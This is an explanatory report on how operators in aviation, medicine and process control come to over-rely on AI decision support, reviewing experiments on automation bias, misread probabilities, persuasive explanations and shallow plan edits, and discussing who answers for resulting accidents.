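# Human error from overreliance on AI decision support in safety-critical work, and who is responsible for the accidents

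## What AI decision support is and how reliance on it turns into error

AI decision support is software that gives a person a diagnosis, a score, a warning or a plan and leaves the decision with that person. A radiologist sees marks on an X-ray image where the software has found something suspicious. In a chemical plant's control room, the software shows a likely cause for a burst of alarms and a procedure for dealing with it. Pilots and military officers get warnings and recommended manoeuvres. In this report, "operator" means anyone who makes decisions with the system's help, whatever their job title.

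Organizations install AI decision support because its advice is usually right. But an operator who has seen good advice a hundred times has little practical reason to doubt the next piece. When that piece is wrong, the operator may act on it and harm patients, passengers or people who live near an industrial plant. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this kind of error since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. The error also raises the question of who is responsible, because the operator made the final decision but usually did not build the system, choose it or set the working conditions.

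### Advice, and machines that act on their own

Decision support takes effect only when a person acts on it, while automation acts even if the person does nothing. An autopilot that the pilot ignores keeps flying the aircraft, mistakes included, but a suggested diagnosis leads to no treatment if the doctor ignores it. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, full automation often suits tasks that need no flexibility and in which the system seldom fails, while in dynamic settings a person should keep making the decisions.

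Driver assistance and autopilots act rather than advise, yet they supply much of the evidence about advice. This is probably because crashes leave records and attract investigators, while a clinician who accepts a wrong risk score may leave no trace of it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, draws on three case studies: Tesla's Autopilot, aviation incidents at Boeing and Airbus, and air defence in the US Army and Navy.

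Some of this evidence applies well to decision support, because drivers, pilots and nurses with monitoring systems all have to watch a mostly reliable machine and notice the exception. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a catalogue for the US Department of Transportation, lists an engine malfunction on a China Airlines 747 near California under over-reliance. These cases cannot show how people weigh advice before acting on it, because the machine was already acting. Death counts are even less useful. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* linked automotive AI in the United States to at least 25 deaths, but that count is some years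 old and does not separate deaths in which the driver relied too much on the car from deaths in which the car failed and nobody was in a position to help.

### The kinds of error

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, so an operator who accepts advice without checking it may commit overreliance one night and not the next, despite behaving the same way both times.

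Overreliance takes two forms. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire message, even after a reminder that five other indicators would show a real fire. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) studies this in breast screening, where an expert reader decides whether to recall a patient for more tests, and software marks suspicious areas on the mammogram to keep the reader from overlooking a cancer. Some readers made more errors on some cases with the software than without it, although earlier studies, which looked at averages, had found that it either helped or had no effect.

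In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff reported a case of under-reliance in process control, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit. Those controllers acted rather than advised, but rejecting them is the same kind of under-reliance as rejecting an AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists possible causes of under-reliance, including users overrating their own abilities and remembering a machine's past mistakes.

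Many of these errors come from automation bias, the tendency of operators to let a system's output replace their own search for evidence. This bias may not always dominate in dangerous work. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts it with research on algorithm aversion, according to which people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. An employer who introduces decision support into a hospital ward or a command post should probably expect some of both.

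### How the research developed

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong. They called overreliance misuse, and said it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglect of automation disuse, and attributed it largely to false alarms. When a fault is very rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will produce more false alarms than true ones, and designers often set the alarm's sensitivity without accounting for this. They used the term abuse for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and said this can cause both misuse and disuse. This matters for assigning blame because an operator's mistake may have originated in a design decision.

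In *Automation Bias*, published the following year, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in scenarios designed to allow both omission and commission errors. They attributed both to a mental shortcut in which people rely on the automated cue instead of searching vigilantly for information. Working out how many missed problems are due to automation also requires knowing how many people would have missed without it.

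In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared participants who had an automated aid with participants who did not. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

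On the six events without a prompt, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18. On the six wrong instructions, the aided students followed 3.92 on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it was right. A manager who looked only at the total would see the improvement but miss a kind of error that hardly occurred without the aid.

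The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They followed it even though they underrated it, so blind faith probably doesn't explain their behavior. Results from undergraduates at a desktop computer are weak evidence of how often a pilot or a nurse would fail in the same way. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, since both faced the same six unprompted events.

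In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and complacency, which is lax monitoring of a machine that seems reliable. They argued that attention is central to both. Operators with several tasks at once give less attention to the one the machine appears to be handling, and both experts and beginners do this.

The term "complacency" is still disputed. Alberdi and colleagues object to it as a judgment on the operator, and they cite Neville Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators under heavy workload may rely on a tool they know is imperfect because it frees their attention for other tasks. In the mammography study, the harmful effects could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software. If so, telling operators to be less trusting will have only a limited effect.

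The most recent broad assessment is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. In one randomised experiment that it cites, 2,784 participants reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions marked as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is very different from running a reactor, but effort seems likely to matter in both. The report's direct evidence that people miss what a system fails to flag and act on its bad advice still comes from older systems without AI. It also notes that researchers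 have little access to records of real use.

### One decision from report to action

At a hypothetical chemical plant, one operator monitors a reactor that needs constant cooling from the control room at night. When several alarms go off together, an AI decision support system displays a probable cause and a plan. This happens 100 times a year, and the AI's diagnosis is right 95 times.

On the night of the accident, the cooling pump is failing. The flow sensor on the cooling line has frozen at its last normal value, so the AI diagnoses excess feed and recommends cutting the feed by 10% and waiting. The operator's screen shows the same frozen value. A mechanical pressure gauge in the pump house, with no link to the sensor or the AI, shows the real state of the cooling line. A field worker can read it and report by radio within three minutes. The operator has ten minutes from the first alarm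 before a relief valve opens and releases toxic gas, and starting the standby pump in that time would prevent the release. The operator follows the AI's recommendation, the valve opens, and the gas injures a contractor outside.

Real experiments have used similar equipment. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant with a suggestion box that gives the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and a short version of the procedure. A comparison group worked without the box and had to find and follow the procedures on screen. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four groups of 23 participants. One group had AI support, and the baseline group had no alarm rationalisation (weeding out and ranking alarms so that operators see fewer of them). The participants were mainly chemical engineering students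 with a mean age of 25, so the results apply more to new recruits than to veterans.

The sequence begins when the AI system gives incorrect output, which can mean showing nothing where there is a problem. This is a wrong-advice case, and the operator has not yet made any mistake.

Omission errors mostly begin when the operator reads the report, because a display that highlights one thing draws attention away from the rest. The operator in the invented example turns to the feed readings and stops thinking about the cooling system. Alberdi and colleagues call this reduced search, and they stress that it doesn't have to come from trust. If a tool produces many false prompts, the operator spends time dismissing them and may cut the search short even when the tool's advice is correct.

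The operator then forms or revises a plan, and what they thought beforehand matters a good deal. Suppose the hypothetical operator had correctly suspected the cooling pump but dropped the idea after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Changing a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing advice is called a negative consultation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, adopts an earlier proposal to measure automation bias by counting these reversals, because they separate the influence of the advice from other errors of thinking. If an operator had no view before reading the advice, there is no reversal to count.

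People may also change a plan because the system flags nothing. In mammography, a reader who had decided to recall a patient might drop the recall because the software marked nothing, even though the prescribed procedure forbade this. Less visibly, the reader may start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling any patient whose images are unmarked. Under-reliance can also occur at this stage. On one of the 95 nights when the invented AI is right, the operator may dismiss its diagnosis and pursue a worse idea. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Lee and Moray's finding that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, which helps explain both over-reliance and under-reliance.

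A check can still catch a bad plan. Skitka separates two ways in which it fails. People either act without looking for other evidence, or see that evidence and discount it in favour of the automated source. A reminder to look should help with the first failure but may do little for the second. For the invented operator, glancing at the flow reading on the screen feels like a check, but the reading comes from the same frozen sensor that misled the AI, so it can only confirm the mistake. The pump-house gauge is an independent check, meaning that its errors do not have the same cause as the AI's.

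The last step is the operator's action. Cutting the feed on a wrong diagnosis is a commission error, and leaving the standby pump idle because nothing flagged the cooling system is an omission error. The same wrong diagnosis caused both, which is probably common outside the laboratory, where no experimenter separates the errors. The feed cut does little damage in itself, but it takes up the minutes in which the operator could have prevented the release by starting the standby pump.

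### The parties who may answer for the accident

Three parties may have to answer for the contractor's injury, and the law places different duties on each. The operator accepted the plan without asking for a gauge reading. The employer, which the EU AI Act calls the deployer, put the system into use and sets staffing, time and procedures. In the invented plant, it left one person to handle the alarms at night and wrote no rule about when to send someone to the pump house. The developer, which builds and supplies the AI system, let the diagnosis of cooling faults depend on a single flow sensor, and the system's display does not show the operator this.

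## How operators misread what the system tells them

Operators with reasonable trust in a system can still follow its wrong advice because they misunderstand what a percentage, an empty alert list or a paragraph of reasoning on the screen means. The developer, not the operator, decides how the system presents this information.

### A probability read as a verdict

Many systems give a percentage, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate. The percentage describes a group of similar cases. If a system rates ten patients at 70% and its percentages are accurate, about three of the ten will not deteriorate. But the operator has to decide about one patient at a time, and can easily treat "70%" as "yes" and stop looking for signs that this patient is one of the three.

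Operators can also misjudge the probability that a person flagged by the system has the condition, often by ignoring the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives figures for AI-supported mammogram reading in a Swedish breast-screening trial. The sensitivity was 80.5%, meaning that it found 80.5% of the cancers, and the specificity was 98.5%, meaning that it cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Someone who hears "98.5%" may ignore the base rate and conclude that a woman called back for more tests almost certainly has cancer.

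Take 10,000 women screened at those rates. About 80 have cancer: the readers find 64 of these, and the other 16 come to light before the next screening round. The remaining 9,920 women don't have cancer, but the readers call back 1.5% of them anyway, which is about 149 women. The chance that a woman who gets called back has cancer is therefore:

64 / (64 + 149) ≈ 30%

The false positives outnumber the true ones because far more of the women screened are healthy. If the same readers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, worked in a clinic where 1,000 of every 10,000 patients had cancer, they would correctly flag 805 patients and wrongly flag 135, so a flagged patient would have an 86% chance of cancer. An operator who gives the flag the same weight in both places will badly misjudge the risk in at least one of them. A developer could calculate the risk for the operator and display "3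 in 10 patients flagged here have cancer", which is probably harder to misread than a specificity.

A percentage can also look more exact than it is. One hospital sepsis model in Sánchez's review had an area under the curve of 0.63 in independent testing. This means that, given one randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A doctor can't tell from one patient's score how accurate the model is.

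Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe a large experiment on what such a percentage does to people's judgment. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate how concerned they were about every patient. Participants worked under four conditions:

- no AI help
- an AI-generated percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
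- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's readings
- the percentage and the annotations together

Participants performed better when they rated their concern higher for the emergency patients and lower for the others. They performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are changes in a measure based on the concern ratings, not failure rates, since a share of correct answers cannot fall by more than 100%. They also don't show how often a ward would see such large declines, because those occurred with the most misleading predictions.

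The participants had enough evidence to reject the bad predictions. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case showed the patient's vital signs and lab results, with or without AI help. Without that help, nurses easily handled some of the cases the algorithm predicted poorly. When they saw the algorithm's misleading percentage for those same cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

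The annotations barely helped, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This may be because the bar answered the question the nurses faced, whereas they had to work out an answer from the annotations. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute the result to laziness or to nurses deliberately handing over the decision. The annotations without the percentage had a similar but weaker effect, so highlighting data can mislead people too.

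Most of these participants were undergraduates, so the results may not hold for experienced specialists. Sánchez reports that in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, the accuracy of 27 radiologists reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. He treats such evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from single studies or simulated reading. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites systematic reviews in which experts were generally less vulnerable than novices but still made both omission and commission errors. Morey and colleagues say that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistake. Both could be true, since experience may help on average and still be a poor guide to whether a particular senior nurse will notice a wrong prediction.

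### A score for one thing read as a score for another

An accurate score can still mislead an operator who thinks it measures something else. The mistake is easy to make when the two things usually rise and fall together.

A hospital in western Romania, for example, uses an early-warning module that continuously scores adult inpatients for physiological deterioration and sends alerts to the nursing station. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* explains that the module is meant to flag patients for review, not to prescribe treatment. A nurse can't determine from a high score what is wrong or what would help, and a patient with a low score may still have a serious illness that hasn't yet affected their vital signs.

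The confusion is harder to spot when a score predicts what doctors will do. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, surveyed 19 physicians about a planned system for treating severely injured children. Most of them wanted it to show the patient's probability of receiving a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. But receiving a transfusion is different from needing one. If doctors had given too few transfusions to some group of patients, a system that learned from their records would give that group low scores. A doctor who read a low score as low need would repeat the mistake. Sánchez lists this kind of problem, training a system to predict a stand-in for the thing that matters, among the characteristic errors of algorithms and calls it "proxy-label misspecification".

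People can misread accuracy figures in the same way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, an older large language model (an AI system that generates text), list the five most likely diagnoses for each of 20 radiology cases. The list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, but the first entry was correct in only 65%. If a hospital's managers heard that the system was "80% accurate" and told staff to start from the top of the list, they would be expecting too much of the first entry.

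The AI's 95% yearly record in the invented chemical plant is an average over every kind of fault, but the operator may likewise read it as the chance that tonight's diagnosis is right. Diagnoses of cooling faults depend on one sensor and could be wrong much more often. If cooling faults are rare, those errors would barely lower the yearly figure.

### Silence read as "all clear"

An empty alert list can mean that the system examined the data and there is no fault, that the system cannot detect this kind of fault, or that a broken sensor is sending it normal values. The screen looks the same in each case. Stein, who writes about AI in nuclear safety reviews, warns that people treat the absence of an alert as information even when it reflects only the limits of detection or incomplete training data.

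Operators are right to take some reassurance when a system raises no alarm, but it is a mistake to assume that no risk remains, whatever the risk was at the start. In the Swedish trial, roughly 8 in 1,000 women had cancer, compared with about 1.6 in 1,000 of the women whom the readers cleared, or around a fifth of the original risk. In the hypothetical clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, the same readers would miss 195 cancers in every 10,000 patients, and a patient they cleared would still have about a 2% chance of having the disease. The absence of an alarm should therefore reassure operators less when they already had a reason to worry.

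An operator who makes this mistake doesn't look, which is probably why Skitka's students missed events that their aid had not announced. Sánchez reports that mammography readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Adding a second person may not solve this. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, and suggests that each reviewer may assume somebody else has checked.

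Repeated use probably makes this misreading worse. Stein argues that an aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its most serious failures after users have learned that they usually don't need to check it. The operator in the hypothetical example has worked with such an aid, and may well take the absence of a cooling alert as evidence that the cooling works.

### A summary read as the full record

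Readers of an AI system's summary can find what it left out only by checking the full record, which the summary is meant to save them from reading. Stein describes this problem in nuclear licensing, where companies submit documents too long for any reviewer to absorb fully. Reviewers have a strong incentive to accept the output of an AI tool that checks these documents, and they may then spend less time with the record itself. Once the tool has suggested a likely issue, they may also search less widely for other explanations.

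An alarm display that hides minor alarms is also a kind of summary. Morey and colleagues imagine an engineer at a nuclear plant whose warning system filters out irrelevant alarms and wrongly labels a gradual drop in coolant pressure as benign. The engineer sees a tidy list and works on the wrong problem while the fault spreads. Filtering helps, since an operator facing hundreds of alarms at once cannot read them all, but the operator needs some way to see what the system has filtered out.

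Operators can misread lists of possible causes in the same way. Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of radiologists GPT-4's five-item lists of possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each item. Such lists are supposed to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. But when the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was also wrong. The corresponding rates were 25% and 31% in another group, which saw only a single suggested diagnosis with little or no explanation.

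Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. They draw on research into fault trees, branching diagrams of what might have gone wrong in a system. This explains why a doctor might stay within the list, but not why so many chose the first item on it. The two groups also did not face the same errors, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the lists. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list, and its single diagnosis was wrong in five.

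Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should organize information instead of making recommendations, so that the person has to do the reasoning. Evidence from emergency medicine doesn't yet support this as a defense against overreliance. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers limited time to decide on treatment for 12 simulated patients. The providers made more correct decisions with an AI summary plus a recommendation than with no AI, even though the recommendation was occasionally wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions compared with no AI. The two kinds of support also did not differ significantly from each other, but with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

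The providers disagreed strongly about the recommendations. Some liked having them as a check, while others thought they lacked nuance and could bias a decision. Some participants used the summary to find abnormalities and check their own logic, which is sensible as long as the summary includes the abnormality that matters. Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that designers should help clinicians evaluate AI summaries critically, which suggests that removing the recommendation does not remove the risk. A doctor may be much less wary of a summary that omits a vital sign than of a system that recommends a transfusion.

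### A fluent explanation read as evidence

Developers often add explanations so that operators can spot bad advice by finding flaws in the reasoning. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one, and readers tend to judge an explanation by how well it reads.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 members of the public in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI system whose answers were wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

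| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed more often with wrong ones than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The relevant comparison is therefore within each column. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true outside an experiment, and most participants never opened one.

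The ratings show even more clearly that explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale for how well the AI had justified its answer, participants gave explanations of right answers 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. An explanation also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% when the answer came with nothing else to 27.6%. In a control room, the equivalent of a follow-up question might be a radio call to a field worker.

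Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions might account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues propose software that highlights such contradictions, although it could not help with explanations that are consistent and wrong.

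Some readers also mistake an explanation for a record of how the system reached its answer. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them interpreted its explanations at least partly this way. A language model's explanation gives reasons why the answer might be true, which may have little to do with how the model produced it. An investigator who finds the explanation in a log after an accident could make the same mistake.

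A plain, reasonable explanation may be enough to make people rely more on an AI's prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the persuasion increased. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion had no clear further effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

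Participants in a study by Marusich and colleagues relied more on an AI that was usually right, but their accuracy did not improve. An analysis that was not planned in advance found that much of the extra agreement came on the AI's wrong predictions, which may explain the result. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct, so they had a better chance to adjust than most operators get. However, their task was predicting exam results, which is very different from running a plant.

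The best evidence for explanations comes from the radiology trial. Spitzer and colleagues assigned 101 radiologists to four groups: no AI, a single diagnosis, the list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, 7.2 over the single diagnosis and 9.7 over the list. Spitzer and colleagues argue that radiologists could check each step against their own knowledge and reject the flawed ones. This is plausible because a radiologist can compare a claim about an image with the image itself, while Kim's participants knew little about the questions they were answering.

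But some of the trial's other results don't fit this account. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with faulty step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when it came with a faulty explanation in the single-diagnosis format (30.6%). When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it slightly more often if the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than if it was right (90.8%). Radiologists who were checking the steps would probably have shown the opposite pattern. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which would have helped the radiologists who saw that format, however they read the text. In cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favored it, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped. Spitzer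 and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

Stein describes an experiment with clinicians across 13 US states in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Employers should therefore not count explanations as a safeguard until someone has shown that they help the operators who will use the system reject wrong advice. Explanations may still be useful for other purposes, such as training.

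### Showing uncertainty and the limits of the system

There is somewhat better support for displaying uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw only the prediction. For language models, Kim and colleagues report that only some ways of expressing uncertainty lead to more appropriate reliance. Marusich and colleagues also summarize a comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to help. Other measures in that comparison reduced overreliance but made people slower, which is a real drawback for an operator with ten minutes to act.

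An uncertainty display shows only the uncertainty that the system can calculate. In the invented plant, the AI could report high confidence in a diagnosis based on the frozen sensor, which would give the operator one more reason to believe it. The researchers at Ohio State University begin their preliminary list of design principles with a broader requirement, that a machine should convey how it is mismatched to the world even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself.

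A developer can build some of these warnings into the system in advance. The plant's screen could always show that any diagnosis involving the cooling line depends on one flow sensor, and how long that sensor's reading has stayed exactly the same. The system could display both messages without detecting that the sensor had failed. Both would give the operator a specific reason to send someone to the pump house, which a general warning that AI can make mistakes would not. A tired operator might still miss them next to a confident diagnosis. Rayo, who has watched a red bar overwhelm everything around it, thinks even a design that follows the principles probably needs testing with the people who will use it.

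## Why operators correct an AI-made plan too little

Some AI systems propose a plan, a series of actions for the operator to approve, change or reject. Every plan has a premise, a claim about the situation that must be true for the actions to work. An operator who edits the actions without questioning the premise makes a shallow revision. In the invented chemical plant, the AI recommends cutting the feed by 10% and waiting, on the premise that excess feed is causing the alarms. The operator could change the cut to 15% or shorten the wait, but neither edit would fix the failing cooling pump.

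A shallow revision can look like careful oversight. An investigator who read the plant's log after the accident would see that the operator had changed the AI's plan, and might conclude that the operator had reviewed it properly.

### What weight of advice measures and what it misses

To find out how strongly advice sways people, researchers often ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for the estimate again. Weight of advice is how far the person moves, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

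weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the system at the invented plant first shows only its diagnosis of excess feed, and the operator considers cutting the feed by 30%. The AI then recommends 10%, and the operator settles on 15%. The weight of advice is (15 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.75, meaning the operator moved three quarters of the way to the AI's figure. The weight would be 0 if the operator had stayed at 30% and 1 if they had switched to 10%.

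The measure works for numerical estimates because the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate all lie on one scale. Researchers can use it to compare people who started from very different estimates. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, it doesn't show whether the advice was right, and it may change when people are short of time. It also requires people to make an estimate before they see the advice. An operator who sees the AI's plan first may have no estimate of their own, and the plan can then become an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments towards it.

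For plans, the measure can be badly misleading. The operator who stayed at 30% accepted the diagnosis of excess feed and will leave the standby pump off, yet scores 0, which looks like complete independence. Another operator might intend to start the standby pump, see the AI's plan and cut the feed instead. That change is far more dangerous, but the measure can't score it because the two actions aren't points on a common scale. Counting edited steps doesn't solve this, since an operator can rewrite nine steps out of ten and keep the plan's premise. Researchers who study plans therefore tend to rate the quality of the final plan or record whether people accept a bad one.

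### How the first plan steers the search for evidence

The most detailed evidence on how a proposed plan affects experts comes from an experiment in aviation that is more than 30 years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute four simulated flights around storms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each of them used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

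- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the program calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
- In the on-request version, pilots could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, and also suggested a route without being asked as soon as the flight appeared on the screen.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group did certain things on the first and third flights.

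| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| First flight: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third flight: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third flight: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

On the first flight, all the pilots chose reasonable routes north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched their own stayed further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues traced this to how those pilots had to work. These pilots drew the route one leg at a time and had to zoom in where it turned towards the destination, which showed them how close the shorter path came to the forecast storm. Some then asked what would happen if the storm moved further north than predicted. All three groups had access to the same weather data, but 18 of the 20 pilots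 who could get a route from the computer looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested how pilots respond when the computer's plan is bad. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and its suggested route went between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Of the ten pilots who were automatically given this route, four chose it, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this result. If the version of the program made no difference, a gap at least this wide between two groups of ten would still appear about 30% of the time.

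Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out at least one alternative in detail before choosing, more than in either of the other groups, so most of them did not blindly accept the computer's suggestion. Several saw the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected it after finding moderate turbulence near its end. They then went back to the eastern route because they had no other option in mind. They checked the western route for faults but showed no sign of considering that the forecast around the computer's route might be wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

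This is why Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A designer can't learn from it which information the pilots failed to look at, or why. The researchers made a similar mistake. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would affect the first flight.

Pilots can also choose worse routes when the computer doesn't suggest a plan. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with more help from the computer, 19 went north. On the third flight, one pilot sketched the same bad eastern route without any suggestion. He chose each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one.

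*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights. Using data from both the pilots and the dispatchers, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking can affect how they assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. Even a conscientious operator may therefore check a plan against a view of the situation that the plan helped to form.

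In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) similarly criticizes many AI systems for pilots because they give a complete recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision process. By the time the pilot sees the recommendation, the system has already defined the problem.

### Editing a plan without repairing it

An operator who has only adjusted a plan may feel that they have reviewed it, because the changes took effort and the result is partly their own work. Recent experiments with language models show that people can make many edits but fix very little, although the experiments don't fully support this explanation.

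He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an agent, a program that uses a language model to do tasks. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency or booking a TV repair, and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions one at a time, some could do both and some neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model.

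Three of the six plans had flaws. Of the participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted a flawed plan to produce the correct outcome, depending on the errand and the group. Participants who could edit the plans were not much better at judging them. On the same three errands, only 7% to 27% correctly judged whether their final version was sound.

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. But average quality fell slightly on a five-point scale, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one editing group and 3.7 in the other. The three plans that had been correct got worse, and so did one of the flawed ones.

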